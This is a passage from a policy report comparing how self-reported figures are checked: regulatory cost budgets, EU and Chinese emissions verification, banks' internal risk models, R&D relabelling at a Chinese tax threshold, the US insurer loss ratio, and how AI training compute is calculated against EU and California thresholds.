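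Each figure is supported mainly by the agency's own economic analysis of the rule. The new order (Federal Register, 2025) also requires agencies to send cost figures each year to the White House budget office, where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews them and publishes the accounts. OIRA is separate from the agencies, but it answers to the president whose target it measures them against.

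In its first account, for 2017, OIRA credited agencies with $8.1bn of savings. It put the total for the four years under the first order at about $199bn. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* gives $211.8bn for fiscal year 2025 alone, and the White House (2025) announced that this was more than in the whole of Trump's first term. These totals include future savings, so they depend heavily on how much weight the analyst gives to later years. A permanent saving of $1bn a year is worth about $14bn at a discount rate of 7% and $33bn at 3%. OIRA applies the same assumptions to every agency, so the figures are comparable, but the assumptions may still be wrong.

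OIRA also reports 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1, but it used different definitions for the two counts. According to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, a regulatory action counts only if it is significant, imposes a cost above zero and is not exempt. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* includes changes to guidance and policies among the 646 deregulatory actions. Only 218 of them changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force. Counting only those gives a ratio of about 43 to 1.

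Outside reviewers have tried to check the account. The centre-right American Action Forum's review of the calendar year, *2025*, found $129.7bn of net savings, most of it from two actions. The group thinks different time periods and exemptions probably explain the gap between its total and OIRA's. It found the ratio of 129 to 1 hard to check because some actions never appeared in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) asks whether the savings come from real deregulation or from housekeeping.

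The largest item shows why savings are difficult to verify. In 2025 the US Treasury cut back a rule that required companies to report who owned them, and claimed $84bn of savings. According to the American Action Forum (2026), the change removed 99.8% of the earlier rule's burden. The $84bn is an estimate of what companies would have spent had the rule stayed. They will not now spend that money, so the estimate cannot be checked against actual spending.

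Exemptions can also keep costs out of the account. In its 2026 update, the American Action Forum counted $7.1bn in costs so far that year from rules that agencies claimed were exempt.

The UK gave the reviewer more independence. A 2015 law required each government to set a target for the cost of regulation to business and to appoint an independent body to verify progress. The Regulatory Policy Committee, a panel of outside experts, became that body. Departments calculated each measure's average net direct cost to business per year, and the committee checked the evidence and calculations before the figure counted towards the target. For the parliament elected in 2015, the government aimed to save businesses £10bn.

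Ministers still decided which measures counted. They left out the National Living Wage, a large increase in the minimum wage, so the total omitted a major cost even if the committee validated every figure in it. The committee also validated estimates before anyone knew the actual cost, so it could confirm that an estimate followed from the evidence but not that it was correct. Parliament abolished the target in 2023.

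### How estimates compare with later costs

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, found 28 US rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety, whose actual costs someone had later studied. They counted an estimate as accurate if it was within about 25% of the later figure. By that standard, the government had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

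The sample is small enough for a few cases to change the result. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, an earlier working paper by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), covered 25 rules and found 12 estimates too high and six too low. If errors in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur by chance about 24% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 14 to 3 about 1% of the time. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that researchers chose to study rules because the estimates looked wrong.

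Estimates of the cost per unit were much better. For ordinary environmental and safety rules, they were often accurate, and the errors went in both directions. The totals were too high mainly because the agencies had trouble predicting how many businesses would need to change and how many would comply. An agency might correctly predict a cost of $1,000 per boiler but expect 10,000 boilers to need the work when only 6,000 did. The rule's benefits would then also be smaller than expected. Villages in Java also reported prices accurately and quantities wrongly, but they inflated the quantities to hide theft.

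Harrington and colleagues also point to unforeseen inventions, which were especially important for rules that used economic incentives such as tradable permits. Another cause is that the affected industry has a reason to complain and supply better data when an agency's draft estimate is too low, but little reason to correct one that is too high. Some agencies also estimated the maximum cost because environmental laws encouraged them to, and some rules changed after the agency had finished its estimate.

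Later work has added few comparisons. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) presents nine case studies containing 34 comparisons and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) draws on studies of 13 significant rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Most of those studies looked at how companies had complied, and only some provided information on unit costs. Together, the three reviews cover perhaps 50 rules, while US agencies issue around 3,000 a year.

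The 28 rules also date from before Trump's regulatory budgets, when agencies did not have to keep their estimates under a limit. Under a budget, an agency gains from a low estimate for a new rule, so we can't assume that these estimates are too high as well. But old errors can still affect the accounts if an agency reuses its original estimate when it repeals a rule. If that estimate was 30% too high, only about $77 of every $100 the agency reports as savings is real.

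### Emissions reports in the EU

A plant in the EU's emissions trading system must surrender a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Few plants measure the gas directly. Most calculate it from the fuel they burn:

emissions = quantity of fuel × energy per tonne × carbon dioxide per unit of energy × share of the carbon that burns

A plant that burns 100,000 tonnes of coal emits 237,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide if the coal contains 25 gigajoules of energy per tonne, the emission factor is 0.095 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, and all the carbon burns.

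Before it reports anything, the operator must write a monitoring plan and get the national regulator to approve it. The plan lists each fuel and material that causes emissions, along with the meters, laboratory tests and calculations the operator will use. Significant changes to the plan also need approval. The operator therefore cannot wait until the end of the year and choose the method that gives the lowest total.

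The rules also limit the uncertainty of each measurement. For most fuels, the maximum uncertainty in the yearly quantity is 7.5%, 5%, 2.5% or 1.5%, depending on the size of the plant and the importance of the fuel. Larger plants must normally meet the 1.5% limit for their main fuels, unless they show that this is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. For the coal plant above, 1.5% is about 3,600 tonnes. Even the loosest limit is much tighter than the 30% margin that the European Commission accepts for estimates of training compute.

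After each year ends, the operator writes an emissions report and hires a verifier to check it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (European Commission, 2018) governs the verification. A national body must accredit the verifier and can withdraw the accreditation. The verifier traces figures in the report back to meter readings, invoices and laboratory results, and normally visits the plant. But the operator chooses and pays the verifier, the same arrangement that led to many false readings in the Gujarat trial.

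The verifier must refuse to confirm a report that contains a material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it exceeds the materiality level, which is 5% of total emissions for most plants and 2% for those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. In the example, 5% is 11,875 tonnes, worth about €830,000 if a permit costs €70. Under the definition in EUR-Lex (2025), a smaller error is also material if it could affect how the regulator treats the report. Operators must also correct any smaller errors that the verifier finds.

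The same definition excludes measurement uncertainty within the permitted limits. A meter that reads 1% low is acceptable, but copying its reading incorrectly is a misstatement. An operator with several permitted meters could still choose one it knows reads low. The verifier can detect this by comparing the plant's fuel purchases and stocks with its reported consumption.

Industrial plants also supply the data used to determine how many free permits they receive. For the 2026 to 2030 permits, operators filed verified figures for their activity from 2019 to 2023. Regulators multiply a plant's past output by a standard rate of emissions per tonne of product, and reduce the result for industries that are unlikely to move abroad. To set the standard rate, the Commission starts from the performance of the most efficient 10% of plants, which it calculates from the operators' own data.

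A plant therefore gains by overstating its past output, whereas exaggerating its past emissions does not directly earn it more permits. Suppose it reports 1.04 million tonnes of output instead of 1 million, and the standard rate is 0.7 permits per tonne. It receives 28,000 extra permits a year before any reduction, and the error is below the 5% materiality level for these data. Regulators update free permits for a change in output only if the two-year average differs from the baseline by more than 15%, so they would not correct a 4% error this way. The verifier has a better chance of finding it by checking sales invoices and shipping records.

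### Falsified coal samples in China

China opened its national carbon market in July 2021. It covered 2,162 power companies that together emitted about 4.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to China Daily. They too calculated their emissions from fuel. A company without valid tests of its coal had to use a deliberately high default for carbon content. This was meant to encourage testing, but it also gave companies a reason to fake test reports. If the default was 25% above the true value, a plant that emitted 4 million tonnes would have to report 5 million unless it could produce a test report.

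According to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*, reports emerged in the market's first month that the consultancy Zhongtan Nengtou had helped companies falsify their data. The environment ministry sent out 31 inspection teams between October and December 2021. In March 2022 it publicly named four firms that had prepared, tested or verified emissions data. S&P Global (2022) reports that their failings ranged from incompetence to active falsification.

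Some emitters had not kept coal samples from 2019 and 2020. Zhongtan Nengtou suggested that they supply fake ones for testing, according to China Daily (2022), and it invented carbon content figures for some clients. The ministry accused the firm of "making false coal samples", as the South China Morning Post's *China's environment ministry slams firms falsifying carbon data* reports. A laboratory can test a fake sample accurately, so the resulting calculation may contain no visible error.

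The verifiers should have noticed that the original samples were missing. China Daily describes two firms that treated the job as a formality. At SinoCarbon, people signed verification reports without taking part in the work, and the firm ignored falsified test reports and obvious arithmetic mistakes. Staff from Qingdao Xinuo walked round plants and took photographs but did not check key documents. They claimed to have examined coal-testing records that some of the plants did not have.

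Chinese rules let provincial governments commission the verifiers, so the emitter did not always choose who checked its report. This should have reduced the conflict of interest, but an independent verifier still needs a reason to check the report properly. The ministry's own teams acted as a second check, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. Because the ministry did not choose its cases at random, we can infer little from four bad firms about how common falsification was across the market.

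### Can a reviewer rebuild the figure?

| Figure | Main records | Reviewer | Can the reviewer rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractor's past costs | Invoices, timesheets, payroll | DCAA | Yes |
| Defence contractor's forecast | The same records, plus engineers' judgements | DCAA and the contracting officer | Only the factual basis |
| Cost of a new regulation | The department's economic analysis | OIRA, or formerly the UK committee | The calculation, but not the actual cost |
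| Savings from a repealed regulation | An estimate of what businesses would have spent | OIRA, or formerly the UK committee | The calculation, and there will never be an actual cost |
| EU plant's emissions | Meter readings, fuel invoices, laboratory results | Accredited verifier | Yes, within the permitted uncertainty |
| Chinese plant's emissions without original coal samples | Fuel quantities and test reports | Verifier, then the ministry | The quantity of fuel, but not its carbon content |

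Regulatory budgets do worst on this test, although OIRA and the British committee reviewed the estimates in detail. The costs of a rule fall on thousands of businesses, which rarely record them separately from their other spending. A department could ask a sample of businesses to record these costs separately from the day a rule takes effect. It would then have recorded costs for new rules and a better basis for estimating the savings if it later repealed them.

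For emissions and defence contracts, the most useful evidence is often a record that the party does not control. A coal supplier's invoices can reveal understated fuel use, and a subcontractor's quotation can reveal an inflated price. No outside record could replace China's missing coal samples, because the coal had already burned. A regulator can require plants to keep part of each sample under seal and can choose at random which samples a second laboratory will test. To check a forecast, auditors would need the company's internal budget from the time of its offer, in addition to the underlying facts that TINA already gives them.

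## Statistical studies of misreported risk and relabelled spending

An auditor with a sealed coal sample or an internal budget can check one party at a time. Economists without such evidence have looked for misreporting by comparing the figures of thousands of parties. They look for figures that change with what the party gains from them while the underlying facts stay the same. For example, if two banks assess the same borrower and only one profits from making the borrower look safe, a more favourable assessment from that bank is suspicious.

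### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The basic requirement is 8% of the bank's loans and other assets, weighted by risk using a regulator's formula. A €1m loan requires €80,000 of capital if its weight is 100%, and €39,200 if its weight is 49%. A lower requirement lets a bank lend more on the same capital.

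Under the international Basel II rules, which took effect in 2007, a loan to a company without a credit rating had a standard risk weight of 100%. Large banks could instead use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and a formula converted this estimate into a risk weight. A bank that used its own models therefore gained by understating the risk.

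Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, tested whether German banks misreported risk, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5m from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted models that based capital requirements on the bank's own risk estimates. Supervisors approved these models one loan portfolio at a time, so each of these banks had some loans whose capital depended on its estimates and others whose models were still awaiting approval. The banks had to report default probabilities for both.

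| | Bank's estimate set the capital | Portfolio awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight under the models' formula | 49.0% | 59.0% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans with lower risk estimates defaulted more often. Germany's recession in 2008 and 2009 does not seem to explain why the estimates were too low, although a recession would make any model based on past data too optimistic for a while. The same banks' estimates for the waiting loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards, while the estimates that set capital were too low in all five years. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues put the understatement at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

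The two groups of loans might still have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues compared estimates for companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, one that already used its estimate to set capital and one whose portfolio had not yet switched to that method. Both banks were predicting the same event, because a company that defaults on one loan normally defaults on all of them. For the same company in the same year, the estimate used to set capital was 22% to 29% lower than the other bank's. At the median estimate, correcting a gap of this size would raise the capital for each €100 of unsecured lending from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09.

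### Does the error grow with the reward?

The capital formula is steep for safe borrowers and flatter for risky ones, so shaving a tenth of a percentage point off an estimate saves much more capital when the borrower already looks safe. Behn and colleagues divided the loans into four equal groups by the bank's estimate:

| Estimated probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 unsecured, using the estimate | Capital per €100 unsecured, using actual defaults |
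|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Replacing the estimates with actual default rates would have raised the banks' required capital on these unsecured amounts by €34.7bn, or 76%. The safest-looking group accounts for €24.4bn of that.

The table overstates how strongly the error follows the reward. Any loan with a mistakenly low estimate falls into the first group, so honest errors would produce some of the same pattern. Behn and colleagues also ranked companies by the average of several banks' estimates at the start of the period, which reduces this problem. The understatement was still larger for safe companies, but the difference between a company a quarter of the way up the ranking and one three-quarters of the way up was only about 7%.

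Differences between banks support the same conclusion. Banks with little capital to spare reported lower default probabilities than better-capitalised banks for the same company in the same year. Banks that depended more on interest income, for which the capital requirement on loans matters most, also reported lower probabilities. The larger of the 45 banks understated risk less, which fits the pattern less neatly.

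The study also compared loans made in the 12 months before and after the new rules began. Estimates for the later loans fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than those for the earlier loans in 2009, and by about one point more in 2010. Loans still under the standard weights showed no such difference. Banks also did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. A supervisor could easily have spotted such a drop, whereas a new loan has no earlier estimate for comparison.

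Supervisors had approved the models, but the banks still supplied the inputs. Some were judgements, such as the quality of a company's managers or the strength of its competitors. A loan officer who left out bad news could lower the risk estimate without changing the model.

### What the banks knew

None of this proves that anyone lied, and Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about outright fraud. They consider several other explanations, including that a company looking for a loan may choose the bank that rates it least risky. If three banks honestly estimate its risk at 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2%, the first may offer the best terms and win the business. Only that bank's estimate then enters the register, so registered estimates are too low on average even though no bank deliberately understated the risk.

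The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans whose risk they understated, including when they lent to the same company in the same year. This is the best evidence that they knew about the risk, because a bank that believed its low estimate should have charged a low rate. However, it comes from a much smaller sample, because the register doesn't record interest rates and the researchers had to infer them from repayments and company accounts.

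Banks had more freedom under the advanced version of the rules, where they also estimated how much they would lose after a default, but their risk weights matched their actual losses less well than under the simpler version. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that supervisors made banks keep using rigid models that had stopped working. If that were the cause, banks with more freedom should have done better.

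Supervisors had a harder task than the researchers because they examined hundreds of models one at a time and did not see interest rates. Suppose a model covers 1,000 borrowers and predicts that 0.7% of them will default in a year, when the true probability is 1%. In an average year, ten borrowers would default instead of seven. But even if the 0.7% estimate were correct and defaults were independent, ten or more borrowers would default about one year in six. Behn and colleagues could find the bias because they had data on 237,985 loans under the new system. A regulator that collected interest rates could repeat their test, and a bank has little reason to falsify the rates it charges its customers.

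### Several banks, one borrower

In a syndicated loan, several banks each provide part of the money. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates that different US banks made for the same syndicated loan. A bank that is more optimistic than its partners about one borrower may know more about that borrower. Private knowledge is a less likely explanation if the bank is more optimistic about many borrowers and becomes more so when its own capital runs short.

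Banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after Plosser and Santos allowed for each bank's usual level of optimism. Across a portfolio, they found differences in the estimated probability of default as large as one percentage point. In the published version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, they add that low-capital banks' estimates were worse at explaining loan prices, which agrees with the German evidence on interest rates. The effect of capital was greater for large, risky and opaque borrowers, whereas the German banks understated risk most for borrowers that looked safe. Outsiders may find it harder to dispute an estimate for an opaque borrower, which could make it safer for a bank to understate that borrower's risk.

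Disagreement between banks' risk estimates is not enough to show bias. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large US banks gave substantially different default probabilities for the same loans, but that only a few banks' estimates were systematically high or low. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) traces such differences to banks' credit models as well as to their incentives and private information.

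Agreement between banks does not prove that their estimates are accurate either. If three banks all believe that a borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting and all report 0.7%, comparing their reports will not reveal the understatement. Detecting misreporting that is uniform across banks requires comparing the estimates with outside evidence, such as later defaults.

### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, limited how much banks can gain from low estimates in its 2017 reforms. Under the output floor, a bank that uses its own models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formula would give. With a standard weight of 100%, €100 of unsecured lending needs €8 of capital, so the floor is €5.80. That is close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied for the safest-looking German loans, and about three times the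 amount required under the banks' own estimates.

But the floor applies to the bank's total, so it would not necessarily have corrected those loans. Consider a bank with €100m of unsecured loans in the safest-looking German group and €100m in the riskiest. Under its models, the bank must hold €15.4m of capital in total, which is above the floor of €11.6m. It can therefore keep holding €1.9m against the safest-looking group, although that group's actual defaults would require €6.1m.

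Also, when the floor binds, a bank with safe loans must hold as much capital as one that has understated its risk, and neither gains by making its estimates more accurate. Regulators had introduced the models partly to avoid this kind of problem. Under the older fixed weights, a bank needed the same capital to lend to a safe company as to a risky one that paid more interest, which encouraged it to lend to the risky one.

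The EU is phasing in the floor under a banking law adopted in 2024, which set it at 50% for 2025 and 55% for 2026, rising to 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, banks calculating the floor may also use a standard weight of 65% instead of 100% for an unrated company if they estimate its probability of default at 0.5% or less. For such a loan, even the full floor is about €3.80 per €100 instead of €5.80. A bank's own estimate can therefore still lower the floor that is meant to constrain it.

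### Chinese firms at a tax threshold

Researchers can also check reported spending this way when a rule sets a sharp threshold. From 2008, China taxed most companies' profits at 25%, but a company could qualify for a 15% rate if it spent enough of its sales revenue on research and development (R&D). The minimum was 6% for companies with annual sales below 50m yuan, 4% for those between 50m and 200m yuan, and 3% for larger ones.

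Suppose a company has sales of 300m yuan, a profit of 30m yuan and R&D spending of 8.4m yuan, or 2.8% of sales. Another 0.6m yuan of R&D would raise that share to 3% and cut the company's tax by about 3m yuan. It could hire more researchers or relabel 0.6m yuan of office costs as R&D.

With a reward like this, many companies will report just enough to qualify. Economists call the resulting cluster bunching. To measure it, they estimate how many companies would have reported each level of R&D without the tax cut, by fitting a smooth curve to the companies too far from the threshold to respond. They then compare the curve with the actual numbers. With invented figures for a 3% threshold:

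| R&D as a share of sales | Companies expected from the curve | Companies observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 2.5% | 120 | 105 |
| 2.5% to 3.0% | 100 | 60 |
| 3.0% to 3.5% | 85 | 140 |
| 3.5% to 4.0% | 70 | 70 |

Here 55 companies are missing below the threshold and 55 extra ones appear just above it. If each company is at the middle of its band, the average R&D share in the first three bands rises from 2.69% to 2.81%, a relative increase of about 4%.

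Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, applied this method to tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year. For 2011, they estimated increases in reported R&D of about 25% for large companies near the threshold, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones.

The companies bunched only at the threshold for their own size. Large foreign-owned companies, which had low tax rates before 2008, showed no clear bunching until the reform removed those rates. The normal cost of research would not easily explain either pattern.

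### How much of the research was real?

Bunching shows that companies reported more R&D, but not whether they did more. To test this, Chen and colleagues used a feature of Chinese accounting, which records R&D as part of administrative expenses. If a company relabels office costs as R&D, its other administrative expenses should fall by a matching amount.

These expenses dropped at the threshold for each company size. The drop was 0.8% of sales for large companies, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. It was 1.3% of sales for medium companies and 1.4% for small ones. No group showed a drop at the thresholds for the other sizes.

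The drop alone doesn't measure relabelling, because the companies that choose to qualify may differ from the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company weighs the cost and benefit of real research against the tax cut and the risk of punishment for relabelling. They adjusted the model until its 30,000 simulated companies matched the patterns in the data for large companies, which do more than 80% of the R&D.

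On average, an estimated 24.2% of the R&D that the qualifying companies reported was relabelled spending. The share varied from about 4% for companies near the bottom of the range to 42% near the top, and it was highest where real research was expensive. Real R&D also rose, by 16.4% at the median company that responded to the tax cut.

The 24.2% is a share of all reported R&D, so relabelling made up a much larger share of the increase. If a company reports 100 yuan of R&D, about 76 yuan is real. Real R&D rose by 16.4%, so it would have been about 65 yuan before the rise. Reported R&D therefore rose by 35 yuan, of which 11 were new research and 24 were relabelled costs. This suggests that about two-thirds of the increase was relabelling, although the calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median.

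Some of the drop in other expenses may have legitimate causes. The tax cut gave companies a reason to search their accounts for real research that they had previously recorded as general administration. It may also have led some of them to spend less on administration and more on research. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop came from real shifts in spending, their other main estimates barely changed. The accounts can't show what managers intended when they reclassified a cost.

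Companies could also have qualified by understating their sales, since the rule depended on a ratio, but Chen and colleagues found no sign of this. The tax authority keeps the invoices of a company's customers, which also record its sales, but only the company's own books show whether a salary went to a researcher or an administrator. Danish taxpayers similarly understated the income that nobody else reported.

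Bunching, like comparisons between banks, misses misreporting that is uniform across companies. Under an ordinary tax credit, a company gains from each extra yuan of reported R&D, so companies at every level of R&D spending have a reason to relabel other expenses. If they all relabelled the same share, their figures would show no spike and no sudden drop in other expenses. The method also needs many companies, whereas a quota for AI safety spending would cover only a handful of developers.

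A threshold may still be the better policy when relabelling is easy, because the tax authority only has to examine the companies that apply. The Chinese programme required an application and a special audit. Chen and colleagues estimated the ratio of tax revenue lost to real R&D gained at 2.5 for the programme. For a tax credit modelled on the American one, the ratio would be only 0.15 if nobody relabelled, but 4.13 if companies relabelled as much as they did under the Chinese programme. The two policies would have the same ratio if companies relabelled about 14% of the R&D they reported under the credit.

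A larger reward can also increase relabelling. In a simulation with a 6% threshold, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points.

### Health insurers and the 80% rule

Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, US health insurers must spend at least 80% of their premiums on medical claims and on improving the quality of care, or 85% for insurance sold to large employers. If they spend less, they must refund the difference to their customers.

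Suppose an insurer collects $100m in premiums and pays $75m in claims. It must refund $5m, which leaves $20m for administration and profit. If its claims rise to $80m, it owes no refund and still keeps $20m. While the insurer spends less than the minimum share of premiums on claims, its sharing rate is zero, because every dollar it saves by bargaining with hospitals goes to its customers. The rule may even reward higher costs because, as Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019) write in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, the law capped insurers' profit margins but not the level of their profits. With claims of $88m, the insurer could charge $110m and keep $22m, if customers would pay that much.

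Cicala and colleagues used the rule's introduction as a natural experiment. Insurers already above the minimum had no new reason to change, while those below it had more reason the further below they were. Claims rose nearly one-for-one with an insurer's distance below the minimum. In their 2017 working paper, *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care*, they estimated that claims rose 7% for insurance that people bought for themselves and 2% for group insurance, and they found no effect on premiums.

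Insurers need not have misreported these extra claims. An insurer can meet a quota with accurate figures by paying more for the same care. It can also offer better cover, and Marone told the American Economic Association that part of the increase had probably reduced what patients paid out of pocket. The Cato Institute brief *Cost of Service Regulation in U.S. Health Care* makes no claim about whether the rule did more harm than good. It notes that even if the whole increase went on higher prices, an assessment would have to count the effort that insurers saved by bargaining less.

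Insurers can more easily relabel spending as quality improvement, the other category that counts towards the quota, than as claims. The hospital or doctor who receives a claim payment has a separate record of it, but much of the spending on quality goes on the insurer's own staff and computer systems. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that enforces the quota and examines insurers' filings, said in a 2022 rule that some insurers had counted overheads such as office space, human resources and marketing as quality improvement. The rule limited the category to spending directly related to better care. If the insurer with $75m of claims moved $2m of office costs into this category, its refund would fall from $5m to $3m without any change in its total costs or its customers' care.

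## Training compute: what AI developers must report and how it is calculated

AI developers must first decide which of the work behind a model counts as training it. They then calculate the total number of arithmetic operations from a few other numbers, rather than counting the operations one by one. The total can therefore be disputed, although it sounds harder to dispute than a health insurer's spending on quality improvement.

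### What the figure decides

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate training compute. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

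The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the leading models. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the leading ones, but it has to supply the evidence and meet the extra duties while the Commission decides. The Commission considers how far the compute figure exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP when it judges this argument. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would still face the presumption if it reported 2 × 10²⁵, but the lower figure might help the developer contest it.

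Two other EU tests use training compute. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" (quoted in Regulatory Oversight, *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). Because integer operations count, a developer can't escape the law by training with whole-number arithmetic. Most duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500m. According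 to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjust a model after its main training. Carnegie reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the law also applies to developers that are still training such a model, so they too have to predict their total training compute.

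The Commission can change the EU threshold itself. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and recommends updates (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

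*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Congress has not enacted any of the bills that would set a federal threshold. Other bills would override state AI laws, but Steptoe thought them unlikely to pass. The US government briefly used a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked.

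### Two formulas

The Commission lets developers choose any method of estimation and describes two. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

training compute = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), and *L* is the number of seconds they ran. *H* is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and *U* is utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the chips achieved. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for the results of other calculations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models.

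The architecture-based method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments on which the model trains. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Tokens count each time the model trains on them, so one model in the Commission's annex, which trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, has a *D* of about 10 trillion.

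This formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network. If such a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, a developer that enters 400 billion will overstate its compute tenfold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the parameters used for each token.

The hardware formula gives the wrong total if a developer enters the wrong peak speed. A chip typically performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so the peak speed must be the one for the number format used in training. A developer that measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak but entered the 16-bit peak would report half the true total.

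### The formulas on real models

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Erben and colleagues give its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the architecture formula, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 7% more. Both figures are about four times the EU threshold.

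Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, these chips would need 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Over the same 68 days, they would perform 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations at 30% utilisation and 4.8 × 10²⁵ at 50%. Anyone can look up the chip's peak speed, and invoices can show how many chips a company bought or rented. Utilisation is much harder for an outsider to establish, and in this example an error of ten percentage points changes the result by a quarter.

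In one example in the Commission's annex, the two methods' results seem to differ by much more. Model H is a language model with 1 billion parameters, and its developer disclosed 370,000 hours of use on H100 chips. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The architecture formula would give the same total only if the model had been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex.

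If Model H instead trained on 36 trillion tokens, the highest token count in the annex, the architecture formula gives 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the hardware figure. The chips may have achieved only about 16% utilisation, or some of the hours may have gone on work that the formula omits, such as running larger models to produce training material. The Commission's annex does not explain the difference, give a token count for Model H, or compare the two methods on any single model.

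Utilisation figures also differ in whether they count repeated calculations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. The Commission lets them leave this repeated work out of the total. A developer that repeats the whole prediction step performs eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. If its utilisation figure includes the repeats, the hardware formula gives a total one-third higher than the architecture formula for the same training run.

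Erben and colleagues compared the two methods using 23 pairs of published estimates and found that the estimates in each pair differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The developers in this sample had disclosed enough for both calculations, and the gaps might be larger among developers that disclose less.

### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore report a run of almost 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in good faith as just under the 10²⁵ threshold, and would not have to notify the Commission. It could also report a run of just over 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP as above the threshold.

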